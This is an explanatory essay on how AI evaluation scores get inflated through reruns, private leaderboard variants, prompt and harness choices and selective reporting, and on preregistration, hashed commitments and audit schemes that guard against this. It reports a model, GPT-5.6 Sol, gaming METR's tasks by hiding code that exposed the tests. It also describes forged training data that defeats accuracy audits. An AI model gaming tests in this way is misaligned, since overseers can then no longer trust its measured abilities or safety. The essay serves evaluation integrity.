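With ten private runs, the company is more likely than not to get a pass for the assistant that fails 8% of the time. On average, it would need about eleven runs to get its first pass. At a failure rate of 15%, the chance of getting at least one pass in a hundred runs is only about 4%. So reruns mostly help models that are somewhat worse than the rule allows, and a pass is still some evidence that a model is not among the very worst.

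### Correcting for the number of runs

Readers who know that the developer published the best of ten runs can correct the score by subtracting 1.54 standard deviations, so 74% on the 500-question test becomes about 70.8%. This gives the right answer on average if the runs were independent and the readers also know s.

The regulator can make a pass mark stricter in proportion to the number of tries. A common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a wrong pass by the number of runs. If the regulator accepts a 9% chance of passing the assistant that fails 8% of the time, the chance in each of ten runs can be only about 0.9%. Lowering the limit from four failures to two comes close, giving the assistant about a 1.1% chance of passing each run and about an 11% chance of passing at least one of ten. However, a good assistant that fails 2% of the time would pass a single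 run only 68% of the time, so the stricter limit would penalize a company that ran the test just once.

If readers see all ten results, the extra runs strengthen the evidence instead of giving the company more chances to pass. The assistant would be expected to fail about 80 of the 1,000 trials, and the chance of it failing 40 or fewer is less than one in 100,000. Honest comparisons between models need extra runs anyway. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

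Readers can't make any of these corrections without knowing N. A published 74% implies a true average of about 74% if the developer ran the test once, 70.8% if it published the best of ten runs and 68.9% if it published the best of a hundred. Readers who were confident that the developer had made no more than 1,000 runs could still conclude that the average was probably no lower than about 67%, give or take the usual error. That might be enough to show that a model is good at a subject. Knowing the 1,000-run limit wouldn't help much with the pass mark, because the 8% assistant would almost always pass at least once in 50 runs.

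Adding an error bar to the best score doesn't correct for selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied what happens when someone tunes a set-up on a benchmark and then reports the winner's score on the same data. Across 11 models with public weights, the reported score was consistently too high. A standard confidence interval described the uncertainty around that score but was still centred on it.

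Even a developer that makes only one run can mislead readers if it decides whether to publish after seeing the result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a relevant case, in which a new model is truly 2 points worse than its predecessor and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. The new model will look better in about 16% of tests. If the developer publishes only those results, they will overstate the new model's relative performance by about 3 points on average, showing a gain of about 1 point instead of a 2-point loss. Knowing that there was only one run would not reveal this bias. To rule it out, readers would need to know that the developer had promised in advance to publish the result whatever it was.

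### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private testing in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor enters a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into a score for each model, much as a chess federation rates players from their games. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

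"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names and did not have to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, the next highest number. Another 16 Meta variants were on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no variants from academic labs. The paper discloses that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

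To estimate what a company could gain, the researchers simulated variants with scores spread around an average of 1200 and took the best score. Their summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but their description of the simulation gives about 50 points for 20. These figures are inconsistent, because by the best-of-N rule the first would need a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27.

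In a test on the real leaderboard, Cohere submitted two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operator that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Cohere then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had done about equally well in internal tests. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

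LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, objected to both parts in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the researchers had picked the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, so the 100 points did not apply to the real site. It estimated that the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. LMArena added that any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024.

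LMArena seems to be right about the simulation, since the gain in any best-of-N calculation is proportional to the assumed spread of scores. It is also right that the identical copies differed only by noise, but picking the best of several scores raises the result by favouring lucky noise. The published intervals of about 21 points on either side imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, if they are the usual 95% intervals. Two identical entries would then differ by about 12 points on average, and the best of ten would score about 17 points above the group's average. That is far less than 100, but the live experiment suggests that even 17 points could move a model past several competitors.

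The two versions of the larger model may really have differed in quality, and if so, a leaderboard should help a company choose the better one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula that separates real differences from chance. If σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates, then the measured lead of the best of N exceeds its true lead by (1 − h²) × κ × σ, where κ is the multiplier from the best-of-N rule (1.54 for ten candidates). The whole lead is false for identical copies, where h² is zero, and a quarter of it is false when h² is 0.75.

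New votes remove the inflation caused by selection, even if nobody knows how many variants were tested. The winner was selected partly because of lucky votes, but votes cast afterwards are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated that September, applies a "preliminary" label to any model that was tested anonymously before release, until it has "enough" new votes. The policy no longer specifies a number of variants or votes.

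The platform is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy still allows providers to test multiple private variants (Arena, 2026). Arena gives the provider the results privately and lets it withdraw an unreleased model during the test. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can pause or stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules that would ban retracting any score and set a public limit on the number of private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's policy ensures that the released model gets a test the provider cannot discard, but readers still won't learn how the other variants scored.

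### Choosing the prompt

Unlike a lucky seed, a good prompt can keep its advantage when someone repeats the test, so h² in the formula above can be close to 1. An outsider who reruns the winning prompt may reproduce the published score and take this as confirmation, although the model would have scored lower with most other reasonable prompts.

Changing a prompt's format can move a score by tens of points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56. Those models are old, but *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still found shifts of up to 30 points from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt.

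It is less clear how far this sensitivity falls in newer and larger models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the format of questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy varied by 7.1 points in the 7-billion-parameter version and 2.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. Gemma-3's accuracy varied more in the larger version, by 5.9 points compared with 3.9 in the smaller one. Models from the GPT-5.2 family also varied substantially. *Brittlebench* (2026) likewise found that leading models and smaller open ones had a similar kind of sensitivity.

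*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that changing the prompt made almost no difference to scores on an entrance exam for American law schools. It compared no special prompt, a prompt that told the model to act as an expert, and one that restricted the format of its answer. None of the eight models showed a significant difference on a set of 1,037 questions, and the leading ones scored between 97% and 99% throughout. A model that already gets 98% has only two points left to gain, so this result may not carry over to harder tests. The smaller models' results varied too much to rule out a meaningful effect. A developer could also try far more than three prompts.

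Nearly all these measurements come from tests of ability. *EvalSafetyGap* says researchers still need to check whether safety tests show a similar effect, and recommends that they publish the exact prompt template and the number of variants they tried.

### Choosing the scoring rule and the harness

Two results from 2026 show how much a score can depend on choices that have nothing to do with luck. In both cases, the organisations that ran the tests concealed nothing and published the alternatives side by side, which is why the size of the effect is known.

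METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by hiding code in its early submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass, so METR had to decide how to score the attempts in which it cheated.

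| Treatment of cheating attempts by METR | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and all three come from the same set of attempts. Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating attempts as failures may hide an ability that the model has but didn't use. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for tasks it didn't do as intended. METR considered none of the figures robust measurements. A developer with the same data could have chosen 270 hours for an advertisement and 11.3 hours for a safety report without leaving out any runs.

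The other case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Software called a *harness* shows each game to the model and passes on its moves. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game from the model's memory. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older part, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that this was the fairer test because its products use the same settings.

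ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then scored GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 62.7% with the standard harness, which provides the same basic interface to every company's model, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize says the standard harness is for comparing models and the adapter is for seeing what a model can do with its maker's own tools, and it labels the two results separately on its leaderboard.

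The 37-point gap between them is more than ten times what picking the best of ten runs would add on the 500-question test. ARC Prize also tried six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, where the third-highest level of effort scored best. Switching to the adapter added at least 35 points at every level, and Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

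Others sometimes repeated the figures without their labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the technology site admits that its own coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra had scored 62.7%.

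## What has to be committed before the run?

If a developer finalizes its harness, scoring rule and number of runs before it has any scores, it cannot pick them to suit the scores. It writes these choices into an *evaluation plan* and preregisters the plan or a commitment to it. Runs that follow the plan are *confirmatory*, and runs the developer makes while still building or adjusting things are *exploratory*.

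*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for preregistering AI evaluations in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase, and at the end of the sixth they add a final report that explains any departures from it. Carro and colleagues also found that recent system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models, contained very little about why the developer had picked those benchmarks or whether it had tried others. The usual justification was that a benchmark was popular.

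### What goes into the plan

Suppose a company wants to show that its assistant rarely obeys hidden instructions to leak a password. It has 100 web pages with such instructions and intends to run the assistant ten times on each, for a total of 1,000 trials. The table shows a possible plan and, for each entry, what the company could do if it left that entry open.

| What the plan fixes | Entry in the example | What the company could otherwise do |
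|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, with the rounding method | Test several checkpoints or roundings and report the safest |
| Test suite and version | Hash of the file with the 100 pages | Drop or edit the pages that cause leaks |
| Prompts and scaffold | Hashes of the system prompt and the scaffold code | Try thirty wordings and keep the best |
| Tools | A browser and a password store | Disconnect the password store, so there is nothing to leak |
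| Sampling settings and hardware | Temperature 0.7, up to 2,000 tokens per answer, one named type of GPU | Cut answers off before the leak, or switch machines until the score improves |
| Rule for seeds | Run 1 uses seed 1, run 2 uses seed 2, and so on | Search for lucky seeds |
| Number of runs | Ten | Repeat the test until a run is clean and hide the rest |
| Grader | Hash of a program that searches the output for the password | Try several graders and keep the most generous |
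| Metric and aggregation | Leaks in all 1,000 trials, with a pass at 40 or fewer | Report only the best run, or move the pass mark |
| Stopping rule | Finish all ten runs whatever the early ones show | Stop while the score looks good |
| Exclusions | None, and an unreadable answer counts as a leak | Leave out awkward cases |
| Grounds for a rerun | A server failure that appears in the machine's log, once at most | Call a bad run a crash |
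| Deadline for reporting | All ten results within 30 days | Wait for a better moment, or never publish |

As calculated earlier, an assistant that leaks 2% of the time would almost always stay within 40 leaks in 1,000 trials, while one that leaks 8% of the time almost never would.

The plan can be short, because it can refer to long files by their hashes. But some things are difficult to hash, such as a grader that is a language model running on another company's servers. The developer can't hash the model's weights and can only name its version, and the other company might change the model without changing the name. Using a grader with public weights avoids this problem.

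The rule for unreadable answers looks like a detail, but Schnabl and colleagues' MMLU score differed by six points depending on it.

### From plan to checked result

The company may not want to publish its plan yet, perhaps because the model is still secret. It can use commit-then-reveal instead:

1. Serialise. The company writes the plan as a file in a format that allows only one way of writing each plan. A hash depends on the exact characters, so "runs: 10" and "runs:10" give different hashes even though they mean the same. The format therefore has to fix the order of the entries, the spacing and the way of writing numbers.
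2. Salt. The company generates 128 random bits and puts them in the file, in a labelled field of fixed length.
3. Hash. It runs the file through SHA-256 and gets a string of 64 characters.
4. Lodge. It sends the string to a record that somebody else keeps, along with a name for the evaluation and the reporting deadline, both in plain text. The record-keeper adds the date and returns a signed receipt.
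5. Run. The company loads the plan, the salt and the receipt into a TEE together with the model and the test. The TEE checks that the plan matches the hash on the receipt, carries out the ten runs and signs an attestation that includes the results and the receipt.
6. Open. By the deadline, the company publishes the plan, the salt, all ten results and the attestation.
7. Compare. Anyone can now hash the plan and salt, check the result against the dated record, and check the model hash, seeds and number of runs in the attestation against the plan.

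Including the receipt in the fifth step shows that the plan came before the attested runs, since no receipt existed until the company had lodged the hash. A date alone shows only that the plan existed by then. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe what AI can do, had a plan on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research. According to its methods section, the plan was time-stamped before the manuscript went online as a preprint. That order rules out a plan written after publication, but not one written after the results were in.

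Instead of using a hash, researchers can deposit a readable plan with the Open Science Framework and keep it hidden until they choose to release it. A salted hash would also hide the plan from the repository's operators, who may otherwise be able to read it.

Without the salt, a plan would often be easy to guess from its hash. Suppose the template is public, the company has already published the model's hash, and a rival wants to know which test is coming. The rival might consider 40 well-known benchmarks, 20 possible numbers of runs, 10 temperatures and 10 deadlines, which makes 80,000 possible plans. A laptop could hash them all in about a second and find the match. With a 128-bit salt, each plan has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes, and a machine making a trillion guesses per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every salt for one plan. A rival guessing the plan may be only a commercial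 nuisance, but it would be worse if a developer could guess an auditor's secret choice of tests and prepare for them.

The salt also needs a fixed length. Suppose the company added the salt to the end of the plan. A plan ending in "runs: 1" with a salt beginning "07c" would then be the same text as a plan ending in "runs: 10" with a salt beginning "7c". Both would have the same hash, so the company could decide afterwards whether it had promised one run or ten.

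### How a developer can cheat with a valid commitment

All seven steps can succeed even if the plan is too vague to commit the company to anything. A plan to "test the assistant with suitable prompts and report representative results" can be hashed like any other, but almost any result will match it. A good check is whether a machine could carry out the plan without anyone making further decisions. The TEE can do part of this check by refusing to start if an entry is missing. Readers can do the rest when the company opens the plan, by assuming that the company settled anything vague in its own favour.

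Carro and colleagues suggest showing the plan to reviewers before the run. Reviewers can catch vague entries. They also make it risky to "preregister" a test that has already taken place, because even a small change they require would mean repeating the test.

A dishonest company could also lodge many plans and open only one. For example, it could lodge ten plans for the 500-question test that differ only in their seeds. The salted hashes look unrelated, so nobody can tell that the plans are for the same test. The company runs all ten, opens the one with the best score and gains about 3.2 points, the same as if it had not preregistered.

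A company should be allowed to lodge only one plan for each named evaluation, with the name in plain text. Enforcing this rule is a separate technical problem. The name should describe the test and the release, as in "password-leak test of the assistant's autumn release", because it is harder to invent many names of this kind. If the name were just the model's hash, the company could change a single weight and lodge another plan under the new hash. If the company has a good reason to test the same release again, it can lodge a second attempt under the original name and report both.

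A company that registers only one plan can still withhold a bad result, so readers should treat silence after the deadline as a failure. If the test has a pass mark, they should assume the model failed. If it gives only a score, they should assume the worst plausible score, which is low in an advertisement for coding skills and high in a test for dangerous abilities. The company then gains nothing by hiding a bad result. This rule will be unfair to some honest companies, such as one that cancels a product before testing it. But if readers accepted such explanations freely, a company could run the test privately first and withdraw its plan whenever the result was bad. The record could show the plan as withdrawn, with the company's reason, so that readers can judge for themselves.

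### Crashes and other changes of plan

The plan needs to list the failures that justify a rerun. Servers do sometimes fail halfway through a run, but claiming a crash is also an easy excuse for discarding a bad result.

METR's 2024 guidelines for measuring dangerous abilities list in detail the failures that evaluators may correct. Bugs always qualify, including crashed runs, wrong time limits, broken scoring programs and agent software that cuts off part of the instructions. So do failures that a little training or better software would easily fix, such as a refusal or an answer in the wrong format. The evaluators may repair the fault and either rerun the task or continue from that point, or they may count the attempt as a success. If the model fails because it reasons badly about a difficult technical concept, the failure stands. A third party can then read the transcripts and check that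 every remaining failure has an explanation and belongs to a permitted category. METR called these recommendations informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

METR's guidelines also treat exclusions and reruns as evidence of gaming if they significantly lower the score. In an advertisement for coding skills, readers should instead be suspicious if the reruns raised the score.

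A limit on reruns keeps the damage small even if nobody can tell a real crash from a fake one. Under the earlier rule of at most 4 failures in 100 trials, the assistant that fails 8% of the time had a 9% chance of passing. If the company could falsely report one failed run as a crash and try again, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. With unlimited reruns, the assistant would eventually pass. The plan with ten runs is more robust, because replacing the worst run with a new one would cut the expected number of leaks only from about 80 to about 76, still far above the limit of 40.

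Other changes will be harder to foresee, so the company should publish every deviation with its date and the reason for it. *Frontier Lag* lists its deviations in a separate section. Where possible, the company should also report the result under the original plan, so readers can see how much the change mattered. METR did something similar when it published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three rules for cheating attempts.

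### Committing to a whole suite

A plan for one test doesn't reveal that the company also ran nine others. Suppose it has ten tests of resistance to malicious prompts, and its model has an even chance of passing each one. The chance that the model passes at least three is 1 − 56/1,024, or about 95%. So the company can nearly always publish three passes, each with a valid attestation and perhaps its own plan.

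A *committed suite* prevents this by fixing the whole list of tests in one plan. The company would have to report all ten results, so readers would see about five failures. If it left out a result, the list would have a gap.

The company can commit to its tests before the run without revealing them. If it has ten tests, it publishes a separate salted hash of each. Readers then know how many tests there are, and the company can report a score beside each hash. It might later reveal seven of the tests and keep three secret, perhaps because those three contain questions about making pathogens. Readers couldn't judge whether the secret tests were good, but they would know that the tests existed and how the model scored on them.

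The suite should also specify any comparisons in advance. Carro and colleagues note that a developer can make its system look better by comparing it with others only where it comes out ahead. The plan can name the rival models and require a score for each of them on every test. If a test turns out to be faulty, the developer can explain the fault next to the score. If it removed the test instead, readers couldn't tell whether it did so because of the fault or the score.

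Committing to a suite doesn't stop a company from choosing easy tests. Imamura's proposal deals with this better by having whoever will rely on the result prescribe the test. A company that chooses its own suite could commit to using it for several successive models, which would make it harder to drop a test just because the latest model does badly on it.

### Exploratory runs

Developers can reasonably object that writing a plan for each run would be absurd, because they may run a test thousands of times while they fix the scaffold, compare checkpoints and look for bugs. A fixed plan could also stop them from following up on unexpected results.

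Carro and colleagues reply that preregistration only shows the order in which decisions were made and doesn't restrict what anyone does. They suggest that developers state in advance which tests they will use to check progress and which they will save for the finished model. METR's guidelines divide the work similarly. Evaluators can improve the agent as much as they like on a set of development tasks. They move to the test tasks only after they have dealt with every easily fixable failure and either all other major types of failure or, if new types are still appearing, the five most important.

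Statisticians have had the same problem with predictive models. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* explains that choosing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive, since researchers often don't care which type they use as long as it predicts well. The paper therefore proposes a two-part protocol, and researchers complete only the first part before training.

A company can make all the exploratory runs it wants, as long as it labels them. If it finds something interesting, it can publish that as an exploratory result and then test it in a confirmatory run with a new plan. Carro and colleagues also respond to the complaint that preregistration adds work by pointing out that most of this work has to be done anyway. Doing it early may reveal that there are too few questions for the intended analysis before anyone has paid for the runs.

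This reply works well for honest developers, but labels alone won't stop a dishonest one. Outsiders don't know how many exploratory runs a developer made, so it could try thirty prompts and report three. It could also rehearse the whole test, write a plan around the best set-up it found and then lodge the plan, and the hash, the date and the attested runs would all still be valid.

How much the company gains from rehearsing depends on what it selected. If the confirmatory runs use fresh seeds, it gains nothing from a lucky rehearsal, but it keeps the advantage of a well-chosen prompt. That isn't necessarily misleading, because the plan reveals the prompt and the company might use the same one in its product. But it would be unfair to compare the result with that of a rival that had tried only one prompt.

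Labels can also get lost when other people repeat a result. Many reports of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% left out the harness behind it. Readers shouldn't discount every exploratory result equally, either. Exploratory results deserve a discount because developers may have picked them for being favourable, which is hardly a worry when a result embarrasses the developer. If an engineer playing with the assistant sees it leak a password, then it can leak passwords, whether or not anyone had planned the test. A plan could oblige the developer to publish serious failures from exploratory work, though outsiders would struggle to check that it had.

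Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol can be counterproductive for purely exploratory work, very short timelines and routine tests with standard methods. They designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams and doubt that it covers everything a large lab has to do for a frontier model. This is a significant limitation, because tight deadlines and the temptation to report selectively are likely to coincide when a frontier model is launched. Their examples also give little idea of how the protocol would work under pressure, since five of the six apply it to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical.

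*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that preregistration does not guarantee *construct validity*, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A company could preregister a "safety test" and follow the plan exactly, even if the test measures only whether its model recognises certain words.

### What developers could adopt now

The most complete list of things to preregister is in an appendix to *Evaluation Cards*, which drew on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice. The list distinguishes between the people who build a test and the people who run it. Before they start, the builders should publish a plan that states what they intend to measure and how they will choose the tasks. Otherwise they could keep the tasks that give the answer they wanted and invent the reasons later.

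Once the test exists, but before anyone uses it, the evaluators should register their methods, hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules and the deviations they will allow. They should also record the score they expect. In a separate reporting plan, they commit to which results, subgroups and comparisons they will publish. During the run, they log each deviation with its time and a justification. The published report should discuss the risk that some evaluations went unreported and mention any cryptographic commitments, such as hashes of plans that aren't public.

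The working version of *Evaluation Cards*, a website that collects results from public sources, includes few of these items. Its designers worried that people wouldn't use a tool that made them fill in a lot of new forms, so they included only information likely to appear in published documents. They left commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, which a card can link to.

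The field for that link was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection. Some evaluations may still have been preregistered, since the website gathers most of its data automatically and its sources may have no place for such a link. But developers and evaluators often leave out much more basic information, such as the temperature setting, which was missing from 93.9% of the results. Where both a developer and an outside party had tested a model on the same benchmark, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers had filled in none.

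At least one person is trying to build the missing software. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* describes a standard file format for evaluation commitments, which its developer has submitted for official registration as an internet file type. An open-source adapter on GitHub, last updated in May 2026, connects the format to the logs of Inspect AI, a framework for running evaluations. The developer says several groups now independently recommend preregistration, but almost nobody has adopted a way to check it. The developer has an interest in saying this because it promotes the tool, but the empty field in *Evaluation Cards* is consistent with the claim.

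A proposal from August 2026 would have labs commit to the model as well as the test. At present, a lab can change a model without changing its name. Under the proposal, the lab would include a hash of the exact version in the model's public identifier. It would run the evaluations for its system card inside a TEE that keeps complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation. It would also place an identical copy of the model in escrow with a third party and commit to a schedule for releasing it, for example once publicly available models are ahead of it on every risk that the lab tracks. Until then, the lab could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

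If the lab released the model, outsiders could rerun the test as often as they liked, with their own seeds and prompts. If the lab had published the best of a hundred runs on the 500-question test, outsiders would find that the true average was about five points lower than the published score. A lab that expects this check might be more careful, even if the release is years away.

The release condition in the example, however, requires somebody to judge when public models are ahead, and those models might trail on a single risk for years, so the schedule should also include a final date. The recorded evaluation also needs a plan filed before it starts, because even a complete transcript of the system-card run can't show whether the lab had already done twenty other runs.

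## Why must the test be unknown when the model is fixed?

A developer that has both the model and the test can run the test privately on its own machines until the score is good enough, then register a plan and make the single attested run it calls for. A log of every attested run would not reveal the private ones. If the private scores never become good enough, the developer registers no plan, so readers see no missed deadline.

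If the software is fully deterministic, the same weights, test and seeds always give the same score, so a private run shows exactly what the attested run will produce. The plan for the password-leak test fixed the seeds in advance, but the company can keep those seeds and search for a prompt that happens to pass. Suppose the assistant really leaks the password in 5% of trials. It then has only about an 8% chance of staying within the limit of 40 leaks in 1,000 trials. Rewording a harmless sentence in the system prompt changes which trials fail, much as a new seed would. If the company privately tries thirty wordings and their results are independent, there is about a 92% chance that at least one passes, and any wording that passes will pass again in the attested run.

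Most real systems are not fully deterministic, even at temperature 0, so a rehearsal can only predict the result. A wording that passed by luck will probably fail the second time. Drawing the seeds after the company has submitted its plan has the same effect. But neither helps if the company has tuned the assistant to the test itself. For example, if all 100 web pages hide their instructions in white text, the company could tell the assistant to ignore white text. The assistant would then pass with any seeds and still leak passwords on pages that hide their instructions differently.

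### A model built to pass one audit

Luck and colleagues show how far this kind of tuning can go when a company uses zero-knowledge proofs to demonstrate that its secret model is accurate or fair. In their main example, an insurance company saves money by denying claims, and an auditor wants to check that its model judges more than 95% of claims correctly.

They describe the cheating as a game. The auditor draws some cases at random from the population of claims and gives them to the company, which then produces a model and a training dataset. The company wins if the model passes on the audit cases, falls short of the standard on the full population, and also does what the company wants, such as denying over 90% of claims. They assume the proofs are perfect, so the company can't lie about which model it used or what the model answered.

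The company can win by forging its training data. Luck and colleagues demonstrate this with a decision tree, a model that sorts each case through a series of questions, such as whether the claim is above $5,000, to reach a verdict. The company first labels the audit cases correctly. For each one, it then invents near-copies by moving one feature up or down by a tiny amount, ε, and labels them "deny". A case with ten features gets twenty near-copies. Finally, the company trains a tree on this data in the ordinary way until the cases at each end point all have the same label.

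To separate an audit case marked "approve" from its near-copies, the tree has to enclose it in a very small box. Luck and colleagues prove that the finished tree approves a claim only if some audit case is within ε of it on every feature. The tree therefore gets every audit case right and denies almost all other claims. Even if the auditor demanded a proof that the company trained the model correctly, the company could provide one, because the dishonesty is only in the data.

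Luck and colleagues tested the attack on six standard datasets covering employment, credit, crime and similar subjects. They usually set aside 1,000 cases for the audit and 30% of the data to measure how the model really performed. They gave the near-copies the wrong answer instead of always "deny", and at the strongest setting they also reversed every label in the ordinary training data. A model trained this way could score over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh cases, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no decision. In a version aimed at fairness audits, the models treated men and women almost equally on the audit cases and almost as unequally as possible on others. Luck and colleagues also report that both attacks work when the company knows only a small part of the audit data.

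The attack worked less well on neural networks. On employment data, the networks averaged 88.82% on the audit cases and 69.83% on held-out ones, even though the researchers had chosen wide, shallow networks to encourage memorisation. They did not try language models, but these can memorise tests too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, when given one problem from the public programming test HumanEval, answered it and then wrote out the next problems in order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval's problems. Developers may not have intended this, since public tests easily end up in data collected from the internet. An auditor should still assume that a new model has seen any test that has been public for long.

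### Could an auditor detect the forgery?

An auditor might try to catch the insurance company by checking whether its training data resembles the audit data. The company can keep the training data secret by proving the result of a statistical test in zero knowledge. Luck and colleagues got around this check by adding many extra copies of the audit cases to the training data, which made the two sets similar in average and spread. Two common tests, Welch's t-test for differences in averages and Levene's test for differences in spread, failed to detect the forged datasets.

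The forged data matched the audit data better than honest data did. In one comparison of people's ages, the t-test gave a difference of 0.65 for honest data and 0.003 for forged data, where zero would be a perfect match. An auditor might find such a close match suspicious, but the company could add fewer copies, at some risk of failing the audit. The auditor could also demand a proof that no audit case appears in the training data. That would catch exact copies, but the company could alter each one slightly.

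Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six prove accuracy but don't specify when the company learns the test, and all three papers suggest that an auditor could use a public dataset. Another relies on the company to commit to its real training data, and a fifth lets the company supply the audit data. Luck and colleagues argue that the cryptography in these schemes proves less than an auditor needs, not that it is wrong. Nicolas Papernot, one of Luck's coauthors, had also co-written the papers on two of the vulnerable schemes, which makes it less likely that the criticism is just an attack on rivals.

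The sixth scheme proves that a company trained its model with *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one person's record. But the company can put many copies of one person's record in the training data, and noise meant to hide a single copy will then be too weak. Keeping a test secret would not prevent this, because the company needs no audit data to do it.

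### Commit the model, then reveal the test

Luck and colleagues propose a template that prevents the attacks on accuracy and fairness audits. The company first commits to its model. The auditor then draws fresh cases at random and sends them to the company, which proves that the committed model passes the audit on those cases.

The security definition has four requirements. Three are close to the usual ones for commitments and proofs: an honest company with a good model should almost always pass, nobody should be able to change a model after committing to it, and the proof should reveal nothing else about the model. The fourth, which is new, is that a company should have almost no chance of passing unless its model meets a slightly weaker version of the standard *on the whole population*. The standard has to be weaker because the auditor sees only a sample.

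For accuracy, suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and passes any model whose measured error is at most t + δ, where δ is a small allowance for bad luck. With n cases, the chance of failing a model that meets the standard is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

The same bound applies to the chance of passing a model whose true error is above t + 2δ. With 10,000 cases and an allowance of 2 points, both chances are below 0.07%. With only 500 questions, the auditor would need an allowance of about 8.7 points to keep each chance below 0.1%, so a model that passed with an error limit of 30% might be wrong 47% of the time. The formula overstates these chances, so a more exact calculation would give a somewhat smaller figure.

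The formula works only if the auditor's cases are independent of the model. Each case is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" at the model's true error rate, and the average of many tosses is unlikely to be far from that rate. If the company sees the cases before it fixes the model, it can build a model to fit them, and the measured error may be unrelated to the true one. The cases must be independent of the training data for the same reason. Fixing the model before the test gives no protection if the test consists of questions the model saw in training.

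The company should therefore commit to the model before the test is drawn or revealed, and run the test after that. The commitment has to cover the system prompt, the scaffold and the sampling settings as well as the weights, since the company could otherwise adapt the prompt to the questions. It also has to cover a single model, since a company that had committed to a hundred variants could open the commitment to whichever one passed. An evaluation plan can fix all of this before anyone reveals the test.

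The person who sets the test may need to commit as well. In a scheme by Kang and colleagues, one of those that Luck and colleagues consider safe, the company commits to its model and the customer commits to a test. Both put down a deposit. The customer then reveals the test, and the company forfeits its deposit if it can't prove that the model reaches the promised accuracy. Because the customer has committed to a test, it can't switch to a harder one to avoid paying.

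The auditor also needs to choose the right population of questions. If it draws 500 questions from a published pool of 5,000, the company can train its model on all 5,000 and pass honestly by the definition above. The guarantee would be correct for the pool, but the model might do badly on every other question.

### Three ways to keep the test unknown

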